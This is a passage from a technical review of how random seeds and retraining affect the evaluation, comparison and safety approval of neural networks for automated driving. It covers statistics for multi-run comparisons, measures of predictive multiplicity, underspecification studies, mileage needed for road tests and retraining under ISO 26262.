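This does not explain why CLOVER varied less than NativeDrive, because both were scored on the same test. If one of the 12,146 cases falls from 100 to 0, the average drops by 0.008 points. The gap between CLOVER's best and worst runs therefore equals fewer than two such cases, compared with about 32 for the path-only version of NativeDrive. The cases may also be less independent than their number suggests. *FeasibleFlow* (2026) counts 136 scenes in the same test set, and these are apparently the recordings the cases come from. By that count, NAVSIM has no more separate recordings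 than the nuScenes validation set.

Earlier experiments with image classifiers and with CILRS suggest that training runs differ less when they share pretrained parts. CLOVER uses a pretrained image encoder and keeps it fixed during the second stage of training, which starts from the network produced by the first. It is unclear from the description of the three runs whether each repeated both stages. If all three started from the same first-stage network, the differences between their scores reflect only part of the seed variance.

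NativeDrive does not fit this explanation well, because it started from an almost entirely pretrained model and still varied much more than CLOVER. None of these researchers trained the same planner several times with its pretrained parts and several times without them, so the explanation remains conjecture for these results.

**Candidate selection** could hide differences between networks. On average, about 32 of CLOVER's 64 proposed paths score above 95, so two training runs may propose or choose different paths and still receive nearly the same score. This is also conjecture, because nobody repeated CLOVER's training with selection switched off. NativeDrive, which produces a single path for its standard score, varied more, but the two planners differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the explanation.

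The measures may contribute to the difference. Path error penalises every departure from the human's path, including a reasonable decision to brake earlier or pass on the other side, whereas the NAVSIM score can be the same for the human's manoeuvre and the alternative. CLOVER's scorer also learns from the benchmark's own scoring rules, while VAD learns mainly from recorded driving, so training may have pushed CLOVER's runs towards equal scores rather than equal driving. Calculating both measures for the same set of retrained networks would directly test whether the choice of measure matters.

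### How many runs does a comparison need?

Klingner and colleagues suggest that an improvement may not be significant if the standard deviations of two results overlap heavily. For small numbers of runs, even this is too lenient. Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation $s$ and each has $n$ runs. The 95% interval for the difference between their averages is

$$(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

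where $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. With three runs per method it is 2.78, so the averages must be about 2.3 standard deviations apart before the interval excludes zero. Two error bars that just touch are only 2 standard deviations apart. The requirement falls to about 1.5 standard deviations with five runs per method and 0.85 with twelve.

Three runs are enough to detect large effects. When Havrylov and colleagues added a training signal derived from the human driver's later path, VAD's path error at three seconds fell from 1.17 ± 0.10 m to 0.87 ± 0.02 m, and its collision rate fell from 1.10 ± 0.29% to 0.44 ± 0.11%. The 95% intervals for the two improvements are 0.30 ± 0.16 m and 0.66 ± 0.50 percentage points, and neither includes zero.

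NativeDrive's main result is borderline: adding the current-map task raised the average score by 0.41 points, with an interval of ±0.37. Pairing the runs by seed widens the interval to ±0.66, which includes a loss. Pairing makes sense when a shared seed affects both scores in the same way, but it may not do so once the training tasks differ. In Fan and colleagues' table, seed 42 gave the worst path-only score and the best score with the current map. The unpaired interval is therefore better here, though still somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried three extra tasks and this was the most successful. In Li and colleagues' closed-loop comparison, three pairs of runs were also too few to tell whether a small gain was real.

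A common rule of thumb helps with planning an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, each method needs roughly

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With NativeDrive's combined standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes about four runs per method, or slightly more because the rule is too generous for such small numbers. A gain of 0.1 takes about 36.

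Comparing collision rates can take an impractical number of runs. Havrylov and colleagues also report that a probabilistic version of the added training signal reduced path error by about 8% and collisions by about 3%. If collision rates vary by 25% of their average between runs, detecting a 3% reduction would take about 1,100 runs per version. They recognise this problem and compare versions mainly by path error, but their abstract still includes the 3% reduction in collisions.

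More training runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few collisions in the test. MOVER's full version had 18 collisions on nuScenes, while two versions that gave every part of the scene equal weight had 29 and 31. Li and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce differences at least this large with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.09, so they treat the differences only as an indication of direction. The evidence is probably weaker still, because their calculation treats collisions in neighbouring frames as independent. They also trained each version only once, so variation between seeds adds further uncertainty.

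### Single-run tables

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Auto-JEPA* that all their benchmark scores come from one evaluation of one selected network, not from an average over retrained networks. They explain that the full NAVSIM evaluation is demanding to run and that its software does not combine results from several seeds. *CLOVER* also uses single runs in its main tables and puts its three-seed check in an appendix. Havrylov and colleagues say that single results are common in the field. They argue that without information about variation, readers can't distinguish progress from chance or detect selective reporting. Some researchers do average over several runs. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, trained their own planner and two competing ones with five seeds each and reported average scores for closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives.

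Training takes far more computing time than evaluation. According to Havrylov and colleagues, a full 60-epoch training of the small VAD takes about 12 days on two A100 GPUs, so twelve runs would occupy the machine for 144 days. They instead stopped at 35 epochs, after about seven days per run, because performance had stabilised sufficiently by then. Even so, their main comparisons, with three runs for each of five versions, would take one such machine about 15 weeks. Stopping early may have changed the spread they measured, but they did not repeat the full training to check. A full training of CLOVER takes four to five days on four A100s.

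NativeDrive shows how a comparison based on one seed can exaggerate an improvement. The main text reports the scores for seed 42. With that seed, the current-map task improved the score by 0.71 points, compared with 0.23 for seed 41 and 0.28 for seed 43. Seed 42 gave the best of the three runs with the extra task and the worst of the three without it. Nothing suggests that Fan and colleagues picked the seed for this reason, and they publish all the scores in the appendix.

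With seed 42, the future-map version also scored higher than the future-image version, 88.67 to 88.40. Fan and colleagues suggest that learning scene structure helps planning more than learning detailed appearance. But the future-image version scored higher with the other two seeds, and their averages over the three seeds are the same to two decimals. The explanation may still be correct, but these runs provide no evidence for it.

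Another of their comparisons has the same weakness. Starting the picture-generating part from pretrained instead of random weights raised the score from 88.48 to 88.82, which they present as support for pretraining. But with seed 41, the pretrained version scored only 88.44, below the 88.48 from random weights.

A favourable seed can also change a planner's rank. NativeDrive leads its group of comparable models with 88.8 points, ahead of ExploreVLA with 88.5. If Fan and colleagues had used only seed 41, NativeDrive would have come second. If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of 0.15, the new one will still lead by at least 0.2 points in about one in six single-run comparisons. If researchers publish only the methods that come out ahead, the published gains will be too large on average. Choosing the best of several runs increases this bias.

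Some small differences reported in single-run papers don't come from comparing two training runs. Auto-JEPA retrieves 300 recorded paths that suit the situation, then selects one using a scorer and a filter that removes paths that leave the road. Removing the filter lowers its score from 91.3 to 91.0, and retrieving 200 paths instead of 300 lowers it to 91.1. The trained networks are the same in each case, so the differences are real for these networks, but they might be larger, smaller or reversed after retraining. Yang and colleagues' scorer contributes 3.7 points, far more than any seed variance reported so far on NAVSIM, so retraining is unlikely to eliminate its contribution.

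Comparisons become even less reliable when researchers copy older results into a new table. Li and colleagues list VAD with an average path error of 0.72 m and a collision rate of 0.22%, while *CLOVER* lists it with 0.37 m and 0.14% under the same averaging rule. In Havrylov and colleagues' three runs of the small version, the corresponding averages are 0.79 m and 0.89%. Differences this large probably come from the version of VAD, its inputs and the evaluation code rather than the seed, but readers can't separate these causes using a single number in a table.

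## Do networks with equal test scores still disagree on individual scenes?

Suppose two networks each look at 10,000 camera pictures and decide whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and each gets 100 of them wrong. Both have an accuracy of 99%. If they fail on the same 100 pictures, they give the same answer every time. If they fail on different pictures, they disagree on 200. With $s$ for the number of errors they share,

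$$\text{disagreements}=200-2s$$

and nobody can work out $s$ from the accuracy.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reproduces a proof, first published by Jiang and colleagues in 2021, that the expected disagreement between two training runs equals their error rate if training meets a condition called class-wise calibration. The condition holds if 30% of the pictures in which 30% of training runs detect a pedestrian really contain one, and likewise for every other percentage. The two pedestrian classifiers would then disagree on about 100 pictures and share about 50 errors.

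Real classifiers can come close to this. Keller Jordan, the paper's author, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and they disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Networks he trained for half as long had an error rate of 5.58%.

### Measures of disagreement

Researchers speak of predictive multiplicity when equally good models, meaning models from one Rashomon set, give conflicting predictions for the same case. Hsu and Calmon describe two measures that compare these models with a reference model $h_0$ on $n$ test cases:

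$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

$\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one other model differs from the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases in which any single model differs from it. If ten networks each differ from the reference on 50 of 10,000 pictures, with no overlap between the sets, the ambiguity is 5% and the discrepancy is 0.5%. Replacing the reference with one of the ten changes only 50 answers, but the answers to 500 pictures depend on which of the eleven networks the training happened to produce.

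*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) collects several more measures of disagreement. If a fraction $p$ of the networks detects a pedestrian in a picture, two networks picked at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, so some researchers double it to get a scale from 0 to 1.

All of these measures compare final answers, which can exaggerate small differences. A network usually outputs a score for each class, and a threshold turns the score into an answer. If two networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.49 and 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 produces different answers, although the networks hardly differ. The viable prediction range avoids this by taking the highest score any of the networks gives a picture minus the lowest.

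Hsu and Calmon's own measure, Rashomon capacity, also uses the scores and works for any number of classes. Let $h(x)$ be the list of probabilities that network $h$ assigns to the classes for picture $x$. The capacity is

$$m(x)=2^{C(x)},\qquad C(x)=\sup_{P}\inf_{q}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(h(x)\,\|\,q\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, with logarithms to base 2. For a given weighting $P$ of the networks, $q$ is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from them. The formula uses the weighting that makes this minimum as large as possible. The result is 1 if all networks give the same probabilities, and it reaches the number of classes if, for every class, at least one network is certain of it.

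The table applies both measures to two networks that score the same picture.

| Scores for "pedestrian" | Same answer at a threshold of 0.5? | Viable prediction range | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | no | 0.02 | 1.0002 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | yes | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | no | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 1 and 0 | no | 1 | 2 |

If the car brakes only when the score passes 0.5, it brakes at 0.51 but not at 0.49, so a driving team has reason to compare the networks' braking decisions as well as their scores.

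These measures also miss errors that both networks make, such as the 50 shared errors in the pedestrian example. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) makes the same point about language models. It uses disagreement and sensitivity to small input changes to decide which predictions a human should check. With several equally good models instead of one, far fewer errors went unchecked, but models can still agree on a wrong answer.

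Two planners that pass a parked van on different sides may both be right, whereas if two classifiers disagree about a pedestrian, at least one is wrong. A useful count of disagreements between planners would therefore include only scenes where one plan is acceptable and the other is not. Ganesh and colleagues allow for this by defining multiplicity for any measured behaviour. Two models show multiplicity if they perform alike on the developer's chosen criteria but differ by more than a set amount on another measure, which could be braking distance.

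### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues developed the current form of the argument that equal test scores can hide important differences between networks. Earlier researchers had noticed that retrained networks differ, and D'Amour and colleagues tested whether those differences affect behaviour in use. They used networks for photographs, medical images, text and patient records.

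For photographs, they used ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, 50 times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. They also took one larger network, BiT, already trained on a far bigger image collection, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times. These runs differed in the seed and in the initial values for the further training, which were zeros in ten runs, drawn from a uniform distribution in ten, and drawn from a bell curve in ten.

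They tested all 80 networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on two harder test sets. ImageNet-C contains the same pictures with artificial damage such as blur or simulated snow, here at the strongest level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, accuracy ± standard deviation | BiT, accuracy ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
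| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1% | 86.2 ± 0.1% |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4% | 55.5 ± 0.8% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8% | 46.2 ± 1.9% |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 51.5 ± 0.8% |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3% | 72.3 ± 0.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |

The ResNet-50 results varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such networks would be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures. The variation increased much less on pictures with altered brightness and on ObjectNet. BiT did better on every test, but its results still varied by 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast, so extensive earlier training had not removed the dependence on the seed.

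A developer could not have identified the robust networks from their accuracy on the ordinary test. That accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on any of the damaged pictures, and accuracy on one kind of damage had no clear correlation with accuracy on another. ObjectNet was a partial exception, since BiT's accuracy on it had a rank correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on the ordinary test (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71).

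The networks also disagreed more on the harder photographs. On average, two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. Most of this increase accompanied a higher error rate. As a share of the error rate, disagreement rose only from 66% to 69% for ResNet-50 and from 46% to 53% for BiT. Class-wise calibration implies a share of 100%, so the networks had more errors in common than that theory predicts. The BiT networks may have shared errors because all 30 started from the same earlier training.

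A larger spread can arise by chance when the number of test pictures is limited, even if no network is better than the others. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared each spread with what they would expect if errors had fallen at random among the networks. On ObjectNet, chance would rarely have produced so large a spread (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). On ordinary ImageNet, the spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20 and 0.47).

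A medical example from D'Amour and colleagues is closer to a change carmakers actually make, fitting a new camera. They trained a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the initial values of the last stage of training. The ten networks differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures from that camera did not easily explain this larger variation (p = 0.007). They also compared how well the confidence of two of these networks matched the actual frequency of disease. The two networks were nearly identical in this respect for each familiar camera but clearly different for the new one.

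### Person detectors with equal scores

A detector for driving has to notice each person and place a box around them. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* includes an experiment with YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The usual score for detectors, average precision, combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are false alarms, over a range of confidence thresholds.

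Instead of retraining the detector, the researchers took one trained YOLOv3 and multiplied its weights by random factors close to 1, a form of dropout applied after training. They made many versions this way and kept those whose average precision stayed within 0.5% of the original's. The versions differed in where they placed boxes, and their confidence scores varied widely. In one published example, four versions had confidences of 0.01, 0.01, 0.82 and 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.5, only one would have detected a person. The examples illustrate the effect but do not measure how often it occurs.

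The experiment shows that equally good detectors can disagree about a person, but not that two training runs would produce such a pair. Randomly perturbing a trained network's weights may produce networks that training never would. On two of the paper's smaller tasks, which use tables of bank and medical data, retrained networks hardly disagreed, while perturbed ones disagreed much more at the same loss. Perturbation can also understate disagreement. According to the paper, the perturbed versions of very large networks may all stay close to the original and miss solutions that retraining would find.

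COCO also differs from driving data, where people may be small, partly hidden or visible for several seconds. To measure the effect of initial values on a car's perception, a researcher would have to train the same detector from several seeds on road recordings and compare the predicted boxes for each person.

### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan argues that when training is long enough, differences in test scores between seeds mostly reflect which images happen to be in the test set. He trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data each time. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the highest-scoring seeds exceeded 95%. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. If their seeds had produced better networks, their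 advantage would have carried over to the second half.

The explanation is that errors on different images are nearly independent. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of training runs that get image $i$ wrong. If an error on one image gives no information about errors on others, each run is like a series of coin flips with different biases, and the variance of the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

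For the 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Subtracting the first variance from the second leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which is his estimate of how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images.

With two classes and class-wise calibration, the variance is approximately the error rate divided by $2n$. For the pedestrian classifiers, that is 0.01/20,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 errors. A developer who trained this classifier twice and counted 93 errors for one network and 107 for the other would have no reason to think the first one was better. Training many networks and keeping the one with the best score would be pointless, because its advantage would disappear on new pictures.

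D'Amour and colleagues also found no more spread on ordinary ImageNet than chance would produce, which supports this argument. Both sides therefore agree about the standard test and disagree about what equal averages imply for individual cases and unfamiliar conditions.

### What equal averages leave open

Jordan's formula implies that the networks disagree. Two runs of a yes-or-no classifier give different answers to picture $i$ with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so the expected number of disagreements is

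$$2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The expected number of pictures on which two runs disagree is exactly twice the variance of the number of errors. For the pedestrian classifiers the variance is 50, so two runs disagree on about 100 pictures. The harmless variation in the score arises only because the networks fail on different pictures. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified a particular CIFAR-10 image correctly, so whether a network got it right depended on the seed.

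A regulator who wants to know the expected number of missed pedestrians can treat training runs with equal test scores as interchangeable, provided that the test data represent real driving conditions. The runs aren't interchangeable for an engineer who wants to know whether the car will detect a person at a particular crossing, because the result may change with the next training run.

Equal averages could also hide a weakness in a rare group of scenes. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 pictures show people in wheelchairs, and one network misses 2 of them while another misses 12. The difference of 10 errors is no larger than the usual difference between two equally good runs. CIFAR-10 seems to contain almost no groups that some runs handle well and others badly. Errors within such a group would rise and fall together across runs, but Jordan checked all 50 million pairs of test images and found only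 five in which the share of networks that got both right differed by more than 2 percentage points from the share expected if errors were independent.

This reassurance carries over poorly to road recordings, where errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together. If the pedestrian pictures came in sequences of ten frames that a network gets either all right or all wrong, the standard deviation would rise from 7 errors to about 22. Anyone who treated the frames as independent would mistake this chance variation for a difference in quality. Disagreements could also have larger effects in closed-loop driving, where braking late once changes what follows.

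The result also holds only if training is stable and runs long enough. After only 4 passes through the data, Jordan's networks differed in true quality, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points on unlimited similar images. Doubling the best learning rate raised the spread on the test images only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the variance in true quality fivefold. He also trained two sizes of the language model BERT further on a small task, 1,000 times each. The standard deviation in true quality was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. A driving team can't simply assume that its own training meets these conditions.

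### Unfamiliar pictures

The main exception Jordan found was distribution shift. He trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet 1,000 times and estimated the genuine standard deviation for five sets of test pictures, again removing the variation caused by the limited number of pictures.

| Test pictures | Genuine standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test pictures | 0.034 points |
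| ImageNet-V2, new pictures collected to resemble them | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs will on average differ by more than 1 point in accuracy on drawings. D'Amour and colleagues measured a similar standard deviation on ObjectNet with a different network, 0.2 points including the noise from the test. Both are far below the 2.4 points for pixelated pictures. The size of the effect evidently depends on the kind of shift, and neither experiment measured it for snow, darkness or the streets of another country.

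Jordan says in his main text that the reason for the larger spread is unknown. In the appendix, he connects the spread with theoretical work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They found that without pretraining, the result depends more on the initial values when test inputs lie outside the range of the training data. The two-weight braking network behaves the same way, since its initial values affect the command only when the two signals differ.

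The ImageNet runs varied in data order and augmentation as well as initial values, so they don't isolate the effect of the initial values. Jordan varied each factor separately on CIFAR-10. Across 4,000 long training runs that differed only in their initial values, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three factors varied. Changing only the data order or only the augmentation had about the same effect. Even multiplying one initial weight by 1.001 led to disagreement on 5.14% of the images, almost as much as using a new seed.

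Networks that did well under one kind of shift did not generally do well under others. Accuracy on drawings explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains similar images, but for every other pair of test sets the figure was below 1%. If driving networks behave the same way, a developer who retrains several times and keeps the network that performs best in rain has no reason to expect it to perform better than the others in snow or with a new camera.

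## What does this dependence mean for predicting and approving a driving system?

A developer can test a finished network and put it in a car without knowing how any other training run would have turned out. The initial values influence which network comes out of training, but they have no further effect once the weights stop changing. They matter again if the developer retrains the network, because the earlier test results apply only to the old weights. They also matter when the tests are too small to reveal the rare situations in which equally good networks differ, and almost any affordable test is too small to do this for fatal accidents.

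### Three meanings of "predictable"

Someone who calls a driving network unpredictable may mean that nobody can repeat its training, that nobody knows what it will do in a new situation, or that nobody knows how the next version will drive. The initial values affect each of these differently.

Repeating the training exactly, with the same initial weights and everything else held fixed, lets an auditor check that the declared data and code produced the network in the car. It gives no new information about how well the network drives, because it produces the same network.

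A trained network is a fixed calculation. Anyone who has its weights and a camera image can compute the command, apart from tiny rounding differences, unless the planner chooses among paths at random. Testing the network is hard because there are so many possible images. ALVINN's camera image had only 960 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{289}$ different images. The initial values don't cause this difficulty, since a network whose training always gave the same result would be just as hard to test.

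For the next version, a developer can at best predict a range. If the results of training runs follow a bell curve, and $n$ runs have the average $\bar x$ and the standard deviation $s$, the 95% range for one more run is

$$\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

When three runs are used to predict a fourth, the margin is about five standard deviations on either side of their mean. The path-only version of NativeDrive averaged 88.23 points on NAVSIM with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a fourth run should score between 87.6 and 88.9, a range narrow enough to be useful. VAD's collision rate on nuScenes averaged 1.10% with a standard deviation of 0.29, so a fourth run could have a rate anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. Both ranges assume that only the seed changes. A real update usually changes the data too, which adds uncertainty that these runs do not measure.

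### The case for testing the finished network

Once developers freeze a network, it always responds to the same input in the same way. Engineers call such a system time-invariant, and the usual methods of verification depend on this property, because a test result is of little use once the system has changed. A car that kept learning while it drove would not be time-invariant, so it would have to check each change before using it, or monitor itself and switch to a backup when something went wrong.

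The history of the weights is therefore irrelevant to the car's safety. If a network passes a good enough test, it does not matter whether it came from a lucky or an unlucky seed. From repeated training runs, the tester would only learn about networks that no customer will use.

The weak point is the phrase "a good enough test". A tester can read a small decision tree and check every branch, but can't read a network with a quarter of a million weights in this way. Engineers have several ways to make up for this:

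- They can split the task into smaller models that experts can interpret.
- They can compare the network with a simpler reference solution.
- They can restrict its inputs and outputs to the ranges found in the training data.
- They can limit how fast its outputs may change.

All of these restrict what the network can do or how developers can build it, but they differ in which faults they reveal. In the two-signal braking example, a comparison with a simple program that brakes whenever the gap closes would expose the network that ignores the closing gap, while a limit on how fast the braking may change would not.

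Mass production makes the test more valuable and more important. A manufacturer copies the same weights to every car, so the miles driven by a hundred cars all count as evidence about one network. Copying the weights also copies any error, so the whole fleet can misread a new kind of temporary road sign on the same day. The manufacturer could spread this risk by giving different cars networks trained from different seeds, but would then have to test each network separately.

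### How much can a road test show?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles an automated car would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. For comparison, they used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a car has a risk $F$ of a fatal accident in each mile, and the miles are independent. The probability that it completes $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. For a car exactly as dangerous as the human average, this probability falls to 5% when

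$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1-1.09\times10^{-8}\right)}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A car that is more dangerous than this would pass the test less than 5% of the time. After 275 million miles without a death, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. (The US rate in 2024 was 1.20, which would lower the requirement to about 250 million miles.)

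This is the smallest possible test, because it allows no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 fatal accidents.

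*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several mileage estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. One of these estimates is from RAND, the research institute that published Kalra and Paddock's report. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on a bell curve, because it was calculated directly from the probability of having no deaths.

Less severe accidents are easier to test for. By the same formula, a test against the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

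Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety in this way. Google had 55 test cars then. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached a combined 8,000 cars in 2025, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. An operator with 2,000 cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would cover 275 million miles in less than 17 months.

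But those miles count as one test only if every car runs the same network for the whole period. An operator who installs a retrained network every three months collects 50 million miles with each version. Driving 50 million miles without a death shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, about five and a half times the human rate of 2013. Large fleets can now drive enough miles, but frequent retraining leaves too few for each version unless some of the old evidence still applies to the new network.

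### What can a retrained network inherit?

A retrained network can be better on average and still fail on cases the old one got right. These new failures are called negative flips. Suppose the old version of a pedestrian classifier makes 100 errors on 10,000 test pictures and the new one makes 80, with 50 errors common to both. The new version has corrected 50 errors and introduced 30. Its accuracy has risen from 99.0% to 99.2%, but a developer who looks only at accuracy will miss the 30 negative flips.

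Changing the seed alone can cause negative flips. Jordan's pairs of image classifiers disagreed on 5.19% of 10,000 test images. If one classifier replaced the other and both were equally accurate, up to about 260 images would be negative flips. The number would be lower if both were wrong on some of the images they disagreed on. For a planner, only a change from an acceptable manoeuvre to an unacceptable one counts as a negative flip. If a manufacturer had replaced Codevilla and colleagues' network S2 with S1, the car would have made far fewer needless stops but hit cars that S2 would have avoided.

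Developers can easily miss negative flips if they mainly rerun scenes that earlier versions got wrong. The old network handled the newly failing scenes well, so nobody had a reason to save them. Some training methods reduce the number of flips, but developers still have to look for the rest.

Retraining a network can make much of the evidence from its road test inapplicable. Suppose half of all training runs with some data and code produce a network that causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and the other half produce one that causes 3. The safer network has a 25% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one has a 0.03% chance. If the developer's network passes, it is almost certainly the safer one, but the next training run still has a 50% chance of producing the more dangerous one. Real training runs may differ far less than this, but a road test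 of one network can't show how much they differ.

Keeping the old result and testing only for new errors can take more driving than repeating the whole test. If both networks met the same situations, the new death rate would be at most the old rate plus the rate of deaths that only the new network causes. Showing by driving that this added rate is below a tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without such a death, ten times the distance of the full test. So the developer needs a way to compare the two networks that requires less driving.

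Recordings of the road test offer one way to reuse its evidence for a retrained network. If the retrained network gave exactly the same command as the old one at every recorded moment, it would have driven exactly the same miles, and all the evidence would carry over. Its first command would have put the car in the same place, where the cameras would have captured the same next picture, and so on. Retrained networks don't match that closely, and once the commands differ, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. A simulator has to work that out. If a difference that could matter occurs once in 1,000 miles, the simulator has to do this at 275,000 places in the 275 million miles, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

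The developer also has to keep these recordings out of the new training data, because a network trained to match the old one on these drives could do so and still behave differently on later ones. This restriction is unwelcome, since a developer would want to train on the recordings of a large fleet.

How much of the other evidence carries over to the next version depends on what was tested. Tests of the brakes and the camera remain valid if the developer has changed neither. The average score on familiar roads predicts the next version's score fairly well if scores varied little across several training runs. Results in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog or with a new camera, are a poor guide because retrained networks can differ far more there, and a good result may hold for only one training run.

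### The case for examining the training process

ISO 26262 is a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection against harm from malfunctions. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, an early discussion of this problem, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) list instability as one of four characteristics of machine learning that affect safety. Training can give a different result even when the training set stays the same, which makes it difficult to debug a network or reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

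They attribute this instability to several optima, which may differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. This explanation is incomplete, as the braking network with its single valley showed. Either way, an assessor who has studied what each unit does in one network can't assume that the same unit does the same job in the next.

ISO 26262 relies on a complete specification of the software. Engineers divide the requirements into smaller parts, write code for each part and check it against its specification. For a trained network, the data take the place of the specification, and data are always incomplete. The recordings did not rule out the braking network that responds only to the brake lights, but a written rule to brake whenever the gap closes would have. However, as Salay and colleagues point out, nobody can write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian. They suggest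 partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which a developer can use in training or check afterwards.

Their objection to end-to-end systems is stronger. Such a network gets its internal structure from training, and retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily. They therefore recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. For networks with a limited task, they suggest a "safety envelope", a set of known safe behaviours from which the network may choose. If an ordinary program enforces the envelope, tests of that program remain valid when the network is retrained, unless the program depends on objects detected by another network that has also been retrained.

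The training process also matters for a network that nobody will ever retrain, because developers rarely train only one network. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the development of a traffic-sign detector for an automated car in Britain. The developers train many different candidate networks and test them on images set aside for the purpose. They score each network by its mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and misplaced boxes, and discard those below 0.90. They also discard networks that are not robust enough to rain, fog and other conditions. From the rest, they choose the network with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.

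The more candidates developers test, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose every candidate has a true score of 0.895, just below the limit of 0.9, and the choice of test images shifts each measured score at random with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each candidate then has a 16% chance of passing. If the developers test 20 candidates and the shifts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

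Hawkins guards against this with a separate set of verification images, created by people not involved in development. A network that had only been lucky would probably fail on these images. But the problem returns if the developers keep testing new candidates on the same images. An assessor who receives only the finished network can't tell how often this happened, so the developer has to record how many networks it trained and tested.

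Further training runs can also show whether a fault is structural. If a network brakes too late for stationary cars, the developer can train ten more with different seeds and count how many share the fault. If only two do, a new seed might make the fault disappear without removing its cause.

The road-test formula can be applied to training runs instead of miles. If $N$ runs with different seeds all pass a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the share of runs that would fail is below

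$$1-0.05^{1/N}$$

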